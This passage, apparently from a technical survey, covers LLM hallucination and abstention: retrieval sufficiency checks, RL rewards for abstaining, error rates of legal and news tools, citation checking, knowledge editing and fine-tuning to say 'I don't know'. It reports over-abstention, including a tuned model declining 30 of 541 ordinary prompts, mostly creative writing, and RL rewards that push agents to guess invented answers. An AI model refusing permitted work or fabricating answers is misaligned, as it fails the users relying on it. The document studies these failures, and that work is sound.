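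Newer models are much better at noticing that a document lacks something. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) asked models for a figure that a long document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one in 98.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 81.4%. Noticing that a figure is entirely absent is easier than noticing that a passage gives only half the answer. Models also still have difficulty staying faithful to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and GPT-5 69.6% on the grounding part of Google's FACTS benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

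### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Because models sometimes answer correctly from insufficient text, Joren and colleagues use the sufficiency verdict as one of two signals:

1. A small rater model labels the retrieved text sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). It reads long text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole if any chunk suffices.
2. The answering model supplies a confidence. For open models this is P(True), from 20 sampled answers and five checks. Closed models state probabilities for their two most likely answers.
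3. A logistic regression, fitted to graded answers, combines the two signals into an estimated chance that the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains when that chance is above a threshold, which the developer sets according to how many questions the system should answer.

On HotpotQA, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on attempted questions by more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds, compared with confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of questions. Gemma's accuracy did not improve on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Chunking may limit the method on multi-step questions, because a rater that sees one chunk at a time will miss an answer that combines facts from two.

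Training the answering model directly worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, 400 of which had "I don't know" as the answer. The model then abstained on 1–2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The results were similar whether they chose the 400 examples at random or from those with insufficient context.

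Suppose we test a model on 100 questions to see what the sufficiency check contributes. The retrieved context is sufficient for 70 questions, of which the model gets 65 right and 5 wrong. On the other 30, it gets 6 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 6.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model decide | 71 | 23 | 6 | +48 |
| Abstain on all 30 questions with insufficient context | 65 | 5 | 30 | +60 |
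| The same, with a rater that mislabels 7% of each group | 61 | 6 | 33 | +55 |
| Abstain on those 30 except the 8 most confident answers (5 right, 3 wrong) | 70 | 8 | 22 | +62 |

Abstaining on all 30 lowers accuracy from 71% to 65% but raises the net score by 12 points. It removes 18 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so it helps whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one third of the credit for a right one. Using a rater that is right 93% of the time loses less than half of this gain, mostly because the rater blocks good answers. The last row adds confidence, which recovers five of the six right answers but introduces three errors.

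A system can also respond to insufficient text by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies, and the first search finds only the medications and diet. A checking model compares the request with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies allergies as missing, and suggests a search for "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of the FRAMES questions correctly when it had four document collections to choose from. But the check can't establish that the missing record exists. If a patient's notes never mention allergies, the system needs a limit on its searches and a way to report that it found no record of allergies, rather than that the patient has none.

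### When a source contradicts the model's memory

A passage that contains the wrong answer passes the sufficiency check, so the system needs some other way to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the model's remembered answer has a chance p of being right and the passage has a chance r, with independent errors spread over many possible wrong answers. If the two disagree, they can't both be right, which leaves three cases:

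- the passage is right, with weight r(1 − p)
- the memory is right, with weight p(1 − r)
- both are wrong, with weight (1 − p)(1 − r)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives its probability. Suppose the model recalls Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District with p = 0.6, and a government page with r = 0.9 names Punta Gorda. There is a 78% chance that the page is right, a 13% chance that the memory is right, and a 9% chance that neither is. At L = 3 the system should give the page's answer, but at L = 9 the threshold is 90%, so it should abstain or report the disagreement. If the model is instead 95% sure and the passage comes from a forum with r = 0.7, there is an 85% chance that the memory is right. Of the two answers, the one from the more reliable source is always more likely to be right.

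This calculation needs a reliable p. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent unaware of its own uncertainty can't properly weigh retrieved text against its own beliefs. An overconfident model will ignore true passages, while an underconfident one will abandon correct memories in favor of false passages. The passage and the model's memory also may not be independent if the passage repeats an error that was common in the training text.

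*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) reports both kinds of failure in legal research tools. Two tools treated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. Lexis+ AI followed an outdated source, a case that still stood but described the old test. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved three articles that discussed the 2022 reversal, one of them in its title, but still gave the old rule. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data over retrieved text when the training data contains far more support for one rule. The tools are closed, so nobody outside the companies can confirm that this happened here.

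In a newer test, the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested responses to false narratives that China, Iran and Russia spread online (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test compared whole products, so it doesn't isolate how a model weighs a false passage against a correct memory.

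Training on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages can make models less easily distracted. Joren and colleagues cite Ret-Robust, a 2024 method of this kind that uses a separate model to judge whether a passage supports an answer. A false passage can still support an answer, so this training mainly addresses irrelevance. Another approach is to prompt the model to write its own answer before it reads the passages, then compare that answer with them and report any conflict. This makes disagreements visible, but the model still needs good confidence estimates to settle them.

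The system can also give the model information about each retrieved passage, such as its date, publisher and legal status. It should do this before the model writes its answer. Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it generated the statements first and then suppressed citations to cases with a warning flag, which removed the evidence a lawyer would have needed to spot the error. Applying the flags earlier would avoid this problem.

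### Training search agents to abstain

Search agents can also learn to invent answers when retrieval fails, because Search-R1 and similar methods reward only right answers. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a question, its searches find nothing useful, and one guess is right. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so after normalisation the lucky guess gets +3 and each of the other nine attempts gets −0.33, even if it was an honest abstention. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to guess and less likely to abstain.

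A small fixed reward for abstaining can teach a model to abstain on almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search without first showing it example searches. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions. Normalisation probably explains why such a small reward had such a large effect. If nine attempts are wrong and the tenth abstains, the abstention gets a normalised reward of +3, the same as a single right answer would get in its place. This happens often early in training, when right answers are rare.

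Their method, AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on how well the model can already answer each question:

1. Train a search agent without any reward for abstaining, and use it to estimate p, its chance of answering each training question correctly.
2. Raise any p below 0.05 to 0.05, so that the agent keeps trying hard questions.
3. Set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to attempt more questions.
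4. During training, compare the share of abstentions in each batch with the expected share, 1 minus the average of p^γ. Lower the reward if the agent abstains too often and raise it if it abstains too rarely. The reward falls to −1 if every attempt abstains and rises to 1 if none does.

Right answers still get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, so with γ = 0.2 it is 0.13 at p = 0.5 and 0.45 at p = 0.05. Ignoring the batch adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when p > 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 0.5 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 0.2, which correspond to error penalties of 1 and about one third.

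Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of multi-step questions, with Wikipedia as the source. The results below are for models first trained to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model. The share of wrong answers and the net score can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | +11.6 |
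| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | +21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | +29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | +25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | +29.9 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL cut wrong answers by more than a third and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prefer this setting because it gives the best harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. It also produced about four points more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same share of wrong ones. At L = 1, however, the best setting is γ = 1, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does almost as well. The adaptive reward is most useful when a developer wants few abstentions, or when training starts without example searches. Without those examples, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

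Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the version of the model that started training without seeing example searches abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while the version that had seen examples abstained on 1.8%. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues warn that, because the reward depends on what the model can already do, the model may abstain more often on questions about minority cultures and other topics that its training text covers poorly.

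### Retrieval errors in legal and news answers

Magesh and colleagues measured how often these problems reach users of commercial tools. They registered 202 legal questions before testing, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, even if the claim was true.

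| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but far less than the vendors' claims of "hallucination-free" citations implied. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool returned a real case by another judge, with a plaintiff named William Luther. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, and several times it reported the opposite of what a court had decided. Its answers were also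 the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

These figures describe products from 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to current versions. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary use.

News answers have a similar problem with sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, EBU, 2025). In its press release, the EBU (2025) reported that 45% of all answers had significant issues of some kind, with serious sourcing problems in 31% of all answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% includes true answers with missing or misleading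 attribution, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

The average also covers large differences between assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. An earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. ASIS gives 37% as the comparable figure for the later study, so the assistants had improved within the year. The broadcasters wanted to repeat the study regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026.

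### Whether cited pages support the claims

A link to a real page is weak evidence that an answer is right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, distinguishes citations that have wrong details or point to a source that doesn't exist from citations of a real source that doesn't support the claim. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims with either error, except in programming, where it is the share of responses that use packages or functions that don't exist.

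| Model | Hallucination rate, all four subjects | Wrong reference, research questions | Claim unsupported, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the wrong references but left many unsupported claims. On research questions, the overall rates of wrong references and unsupported claims with search were 52.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.6% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting the wrong references shows that about 49% of GPT-5.2's claims with a correct reference still lacked support, compared with 24% for Opus. One cause was that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they cited papers they hadn't read in full. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Opus cited encyclopaedias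 more often, which probably explains part of the difference. With search, GPT-5.2's overall rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, because earlier answers stay in the model's context. A system that removes an incorrect reference from the displayed answer should therefore also delete it from the conversation history.

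Users can't be relied on to catch these errors. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. A developer could instead run a check like the one that Fan and colleagues built for grading:

1. Extract each factual claim together with its citation.
2. Find the cited source and fetch its full text, including PDFs. Search again if the evidence is inadequate, up to five times.
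3. Select the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Judge separately whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim.

The check reads the full text because a search snippet may omit the table or footnote that shows whether the source supports the claim. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the check agreed with human graders on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of judgements about support, while the two graders agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support. If used to filter live answers, it would catch most invented references but would misjudge whether the source supports the claim about one time in eight.

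## Adding new facts to the model's weights

A developer with access to the weights can train the model to recall a missing fact rather than retrieve it every time a user asks. Knowledge editing computes a small change to a few weights for each fact. Continued pretraining resumes next-word training on text about the new material. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with answers.

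### Rewriting a single fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, grew out of an attempt to find where a model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL three times:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations at every layer and token.
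2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of this effect passed through the feed-forward modules of the middle layers, which process each token separately. The researchers proposed that these modules work like a lookup table, taking in numbers that represent the subject (the key) and producing numbers that represent its properties (the value).

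ROME rewrites one entry in this table. Let W be the matrix of weights that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Compute its key, k\*, by averaging the module's activations for "Space Needle" after various random openings.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

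where C summarises the keys that the module receives when it reads Wikipedia.

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output in the same direction as for k\*, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a subject with an unrelated key, but the output for a landmark with a similar key may shift part of the way toward Paris.

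*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once. It spreads each change over several layers and chooses the weights that best fit the new facts and the old keys together. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME instead, the model gave only 21.0% of the new answers and got 0.9% of the unrelated facts right.

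### Why the reported success shrank

Such figures came from lenient tests. Testers fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked only whether it predicted each next token, so an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions. They also ignored anything beyond the length of the correct answer, though edited models often keep writing past that point. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which passes if the tester reads only the first two words.

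In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly before editing. The models wrote freely, and another model graded each whole answer. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded on 38.5% of single edits on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and add a separate memory.

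| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, free answers | 1,000 edits in a row, free answers | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

A single ROME edit works about two times in three, but a long series of edits ruins the model. GRACE preserves the model's other knowledge but almost never produces the new answer. MEMIT does best when it makes all its edits in one batch, but no method exceeded 30% for 1,000 edits at any batch size. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that a model's knowledge of facts related to the edited ones deteriorates steadily as edits accumulate.

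Newer editing methods stay effective for longer. *EtCon* (2025) fine-tunes the model in a restrained way, then applies reinforcement learning so that the model uses the new fact when it writes freely. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 56.8 on Yang and colleagues' questions, 35.7 points above the next best method. But its locality scores, which measure how well the model preserves its answers to unrelated questions, were only 24–34% across the tests. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), another new method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

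### Restating a source many times

Continued pretraining suits whole documents. Repeating a small collection teaches a model little, because it needs to meet each fact in many different forms before it can use it. EntiGraph, a method from Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, generates these forms:

1. A strong model lists the people, places and ideas in a document.
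2. For pairs and sets of three items from the list, it writes a text on how they relate to one another in that document.
3. The developer trains the target model on these texts.

A document with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, enough for 1,330 different texts. Yang and colleagues expanded 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) adds that the training made two passes over this text and mixed in general web text. On multiple-choice questions about the books, training gave the model 80% of the improvement that the original model got from access to the documents. Retrieval also worked better with the trained model than with the original one, so the two methods complement each other.

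In Active Reading, a model proposes its own strategies for studying a given document, such as placing its events on a timeline or quizzing itself, and then applies each one separately. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method. The first set of questions below covers obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the second covers information from companies' financial filings.

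| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, without knowledge of the test | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Generated questions covered slightly more of the tested answers than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to variety, since Active Reading texts about the same document shared fewer phrases. The score in the last row is easy to beat on the Wikipedia questions, because a base model of this size is poor at answering from a document it is given. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct reached 90.6% with the right document.

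Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia articles sharply reduced accuracy on the original questions, but a much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored it. With these changes, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. When a partly trained model hasn't learned a fact, it tends to give a plausible wrong answer. For example, when asked who received a certain award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

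### The hazard of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Question-and-answer pairs are easy to write and teach a model the right format, but they are a risky way to add facts. Gekhman and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with PaLM 2-S. They sorted facts by whether the model already knew them, then built fine-tuning sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0 to 100%. They tested the models on other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew. They either stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes, until the model had learned every example.

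The model learned known examples much faster. At the peak it had learned most of them but only a few of the unknown ones, which had done little harm by then. The damage came later. A model trained only on unknown facts went from 37.5% accuracy at the peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the training sets, a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

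accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned both. On question types that weren't in the training set, the effect of U was smaller (−3.0) but still negative.

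Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know" also helped. Training on facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others worked better than training on facts it always got right, with peak accuracies of 43.6% and 40.5% respectively.

### Interference between similar names

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests three explanations for this damage. The model might learn to answer without knowledge, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had lifelike names, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million lifelike names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points,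 while training on codes lowered it by at most 4.

Limited capacity can't explain that gap, because both groups contained the same number of facts. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, names that were part code caused intermediate losses, which were larger when the model's activations for the names were more similar to those for real cities. This fits the ROME formula, in which a change made for one key also affects similar keys. It doesn't fully rule out the habit explanation, since a model might learn to guess only about names like those it saw in training.

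The proposed remedy, self-distillation, holds the model's outputs in place while it learns:

1. Fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, to teach it the format.
2. Freeze a copy.
3. Continue on known and unknown facts together, minimising

prediction loss + λ × (divergence of the next-token probabilities from the copy's)

With λ = 1 and 8,000 facts of each kind, accuracy on other known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights worked far less well. A developer who wants the model to learn only the format can instead train just the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Trained this way, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a general set of instructions,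 although attention-only training produced somewhat less helpful answers than ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments covered models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Training only on claims the model can recall

In real training data, one answer may contain a dozen claims, some of them unknown to the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, remove these with a method called Recall Rewrite:

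1. A teacher model splits the example answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The model to be trained answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The teacher rewrites the example without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes an abstention.

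They applied this to 3,468 conversations and trained Qwen3-4B on the result. When the model wrote biographies of 500 people, the share of claims that an automatic checker could support rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model also abstained on 252 people instead of 4. Based on the published counts, supported claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600 and unsupported ones from about 9,000 to 2,000. Under the scoring rule with error penalty L, this change raises the score if L is above roughly 0.36. On a broader set of topics, where ordinary fine-tuning already produced 76.6% supported claims, the method raises the score only if L is above about 1.5.

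To isolate the cause, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they kept the prompts and the number of abstentions fixed and varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. With 100% known claims, 51.8% of the claims in biographies had support. The figure was about 39% at both 50% and 0%, so cleaning only half the dataset brought no visible benefit.

Becker and colleagues also tested three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The rates for answerable questions can be calculated from the precision and recall they published.

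| Why the unanswerable questions have no answer | Abstained on unanswerable, ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Abstained on answerable, ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Over-abstention roughly doubled in every set. The share of correct decisions fell by about 2 points on false premises and rose by 3 to 4 points on the other two sets, so the model mostly became more cautious rather than better at judging when to abstain. It also declined tasks that need no facts. In an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

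### Choosing between weights and retrieval

| | Editing | Continued pretraining | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Seconds of computing per fact, plus testing | Large amounts of generated text, plus training | An index, then a search and a longer prompt for each question |
| Freshness | Current as of the last edit | Current as of the last training run | Current as of the last index update |
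| Traceability | No source to cite | No source to cite | Can cite the passage and its date |
| Side effects | Damage to other facts, which grows with each edit | Lost abilities, unless general text is mixed in | Poor passages can mislead the model, but the weights stay intact |

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive and a developer edits the model's weights to match. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to a LLaMA model took 3.6 hours, or 1.3 seconds each. But the developer must then check that the edit holds in paraphrased questions and free-form answers and hasn't changed answers about similar companies, and about a third of single edits fail even with the better methods. The edit is also tied to the company's name, so a question that starts from the new executive's name may still get the old answer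 or none. Correcting one document in a search index avoids these problems. Editing makes more sense for an open model that has to run without search and needs very few corrections. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the mathematical form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer and which kind of fact someone changed, which helps with auditing but doesn't tell a user where the new fact came from.

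For a private document collection, retrieval is the better starting point, because a developer can delete a document or hide it from some users, and can't easily do either with facts in the weights. Retrieval is also cheaper at low volumes. If each question needs 2,000 tokens of retrieved text, the 455 million tokens that EntiGraph generated would cover about 230,000 questions, and that leaves out the cost of training. Lin and colleagues, who developed Active Reading, didn't test it against a working retrieval system, but they acknowledge that such systems come close to the results of putting the right document in the prompt. On the full set of financial questions, many of which require reasoning, Active Reading reached 26.8%, while the model without that training reached 44.4% when given the right document. Training is worth considering when the documents rarely change and users ask about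 them constantly, or when answers depend on connections across many documents. Even then, the EntiGraph results favour keeping retrieval as well.

Neither way of changing the weights can keep up with news that changes daily. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ROME and MEMIT had severely damaged the models by 1,000 edits, a total that a newsroom adding 50 facts a day would reach in 20 days. Continued pretraining would require new synthetic text, another training run, and new safety and accuracy tests for each day's news. A retrieval system can use an article as soon as it is indexed and drop it as soon as the publisher corrects it.

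## Fine-tuning a model to say it does not know

Some questions stay unanswered after a system has tried recall and search, and some systems have no search at all. In these cases the model should abstain, and supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach it to do so. The basic recipe has six steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers and set some aside for testing.
2. Put each remaining question to the model, once or several times, as in the sorting procedure described earlier.
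3. If the share of right answers reaches a cut-off, keep the right answer as the training example.
4. If it doesn't, replace the answer with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.
6. Put the test questions to the original and the tuned model. Count how many wrong answers have disappeared and how many right answers have disappeared with them.

The labels fit only the model that produced them, because another model knows different facts.

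Suppose Model A from the 100-question example, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, goes through this training. The counts are invented.

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 52 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 wrong | 2 | 12 | 26 |

The tuned model gets 54 right and 14 wrong, so its net score rises from +20 to +40. It has 6 fewer right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones, so the training improves the score if the error penalty L is above 6/26, or about 0.23. For any abstention method, the break-even penalty is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers removed.

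### Early versions and a production system

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring the two effects separately. Prudence is the trained model's abstention rate on questions that it answers correctly neither before nor after training. Over-caution is the share of previously correct answers that the model now withholds. In the example, prudence is 26/38, or 68%, and over-caution is 6/60, or 10%. A model that always abstained would score 100% on both.

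Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions and trained Llama 2 Chat 13B in several ways. The simplest method kept an answer if at least one of the ten samples was right. A second also put a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" before each answer. A third used all ten samples as training examples but replaced the wrong ones with abstentions, so a question the model got right nine times produced nine answers and one abstention. The table shows results on held-out trivia questions and on questions that people had typed into Google.

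| Method | Prudence, trivia | Over-caution, trivia | Prudence, Google questions | Over-caution, Google questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt permits abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| One label per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| One label per question, confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% |
| One label per sampled answer | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

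The third method probably gained from its finer labels, which distinguish a question the model gets right nine times in ten from one it gets right one time in ten. It was also the most over-cautious. The two methods tested on other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing, did not noticeably harm performance. The average rating GPT-4 gave went from 8.62 out of 10 to 8.56 at worst.

The main version of *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reference answer to every training question. It then adds a line asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own attempt was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At answer time, the system asks the model whether it is sure and can withhold any answer with low certainty. A variant replaces the reference answer with an abstention.

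Keeping the reference answers means training the model on facts it doesn't know. This carries the risk that Gekhman and colleagues later measured, although R-Tuning limited the harm by making only one pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues scored R-Tuning by average precision, which sorts answers by confidence and averages the share of correct ones above each cut-off. With LLaMA-13B on MMLU subjects from the training set, R-Tuning scored 68.9 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.9. Choosing which examples to mark "unsure" by the spread of ten sampled answers, instead of by checking one attempt, gave a higher score in 8 of 12 comparisons.

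Meta used a version of the recipe in a released model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers had Llama 3 generate a factual question about a snippet of text and answer it several times. The model then graded the answers against the snippet and rated how informative they were. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated an abstention as a training example. This process needs no human answer key, and it targets confident errors instead of hesitant ones. The developers also added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics, where false or contradictory statements are common. They followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge.

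### Why tuned models abstain too often

The basic recipe can eliminate many of a model's correct answers. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, the source of the Google questions above. The paper attributes such over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

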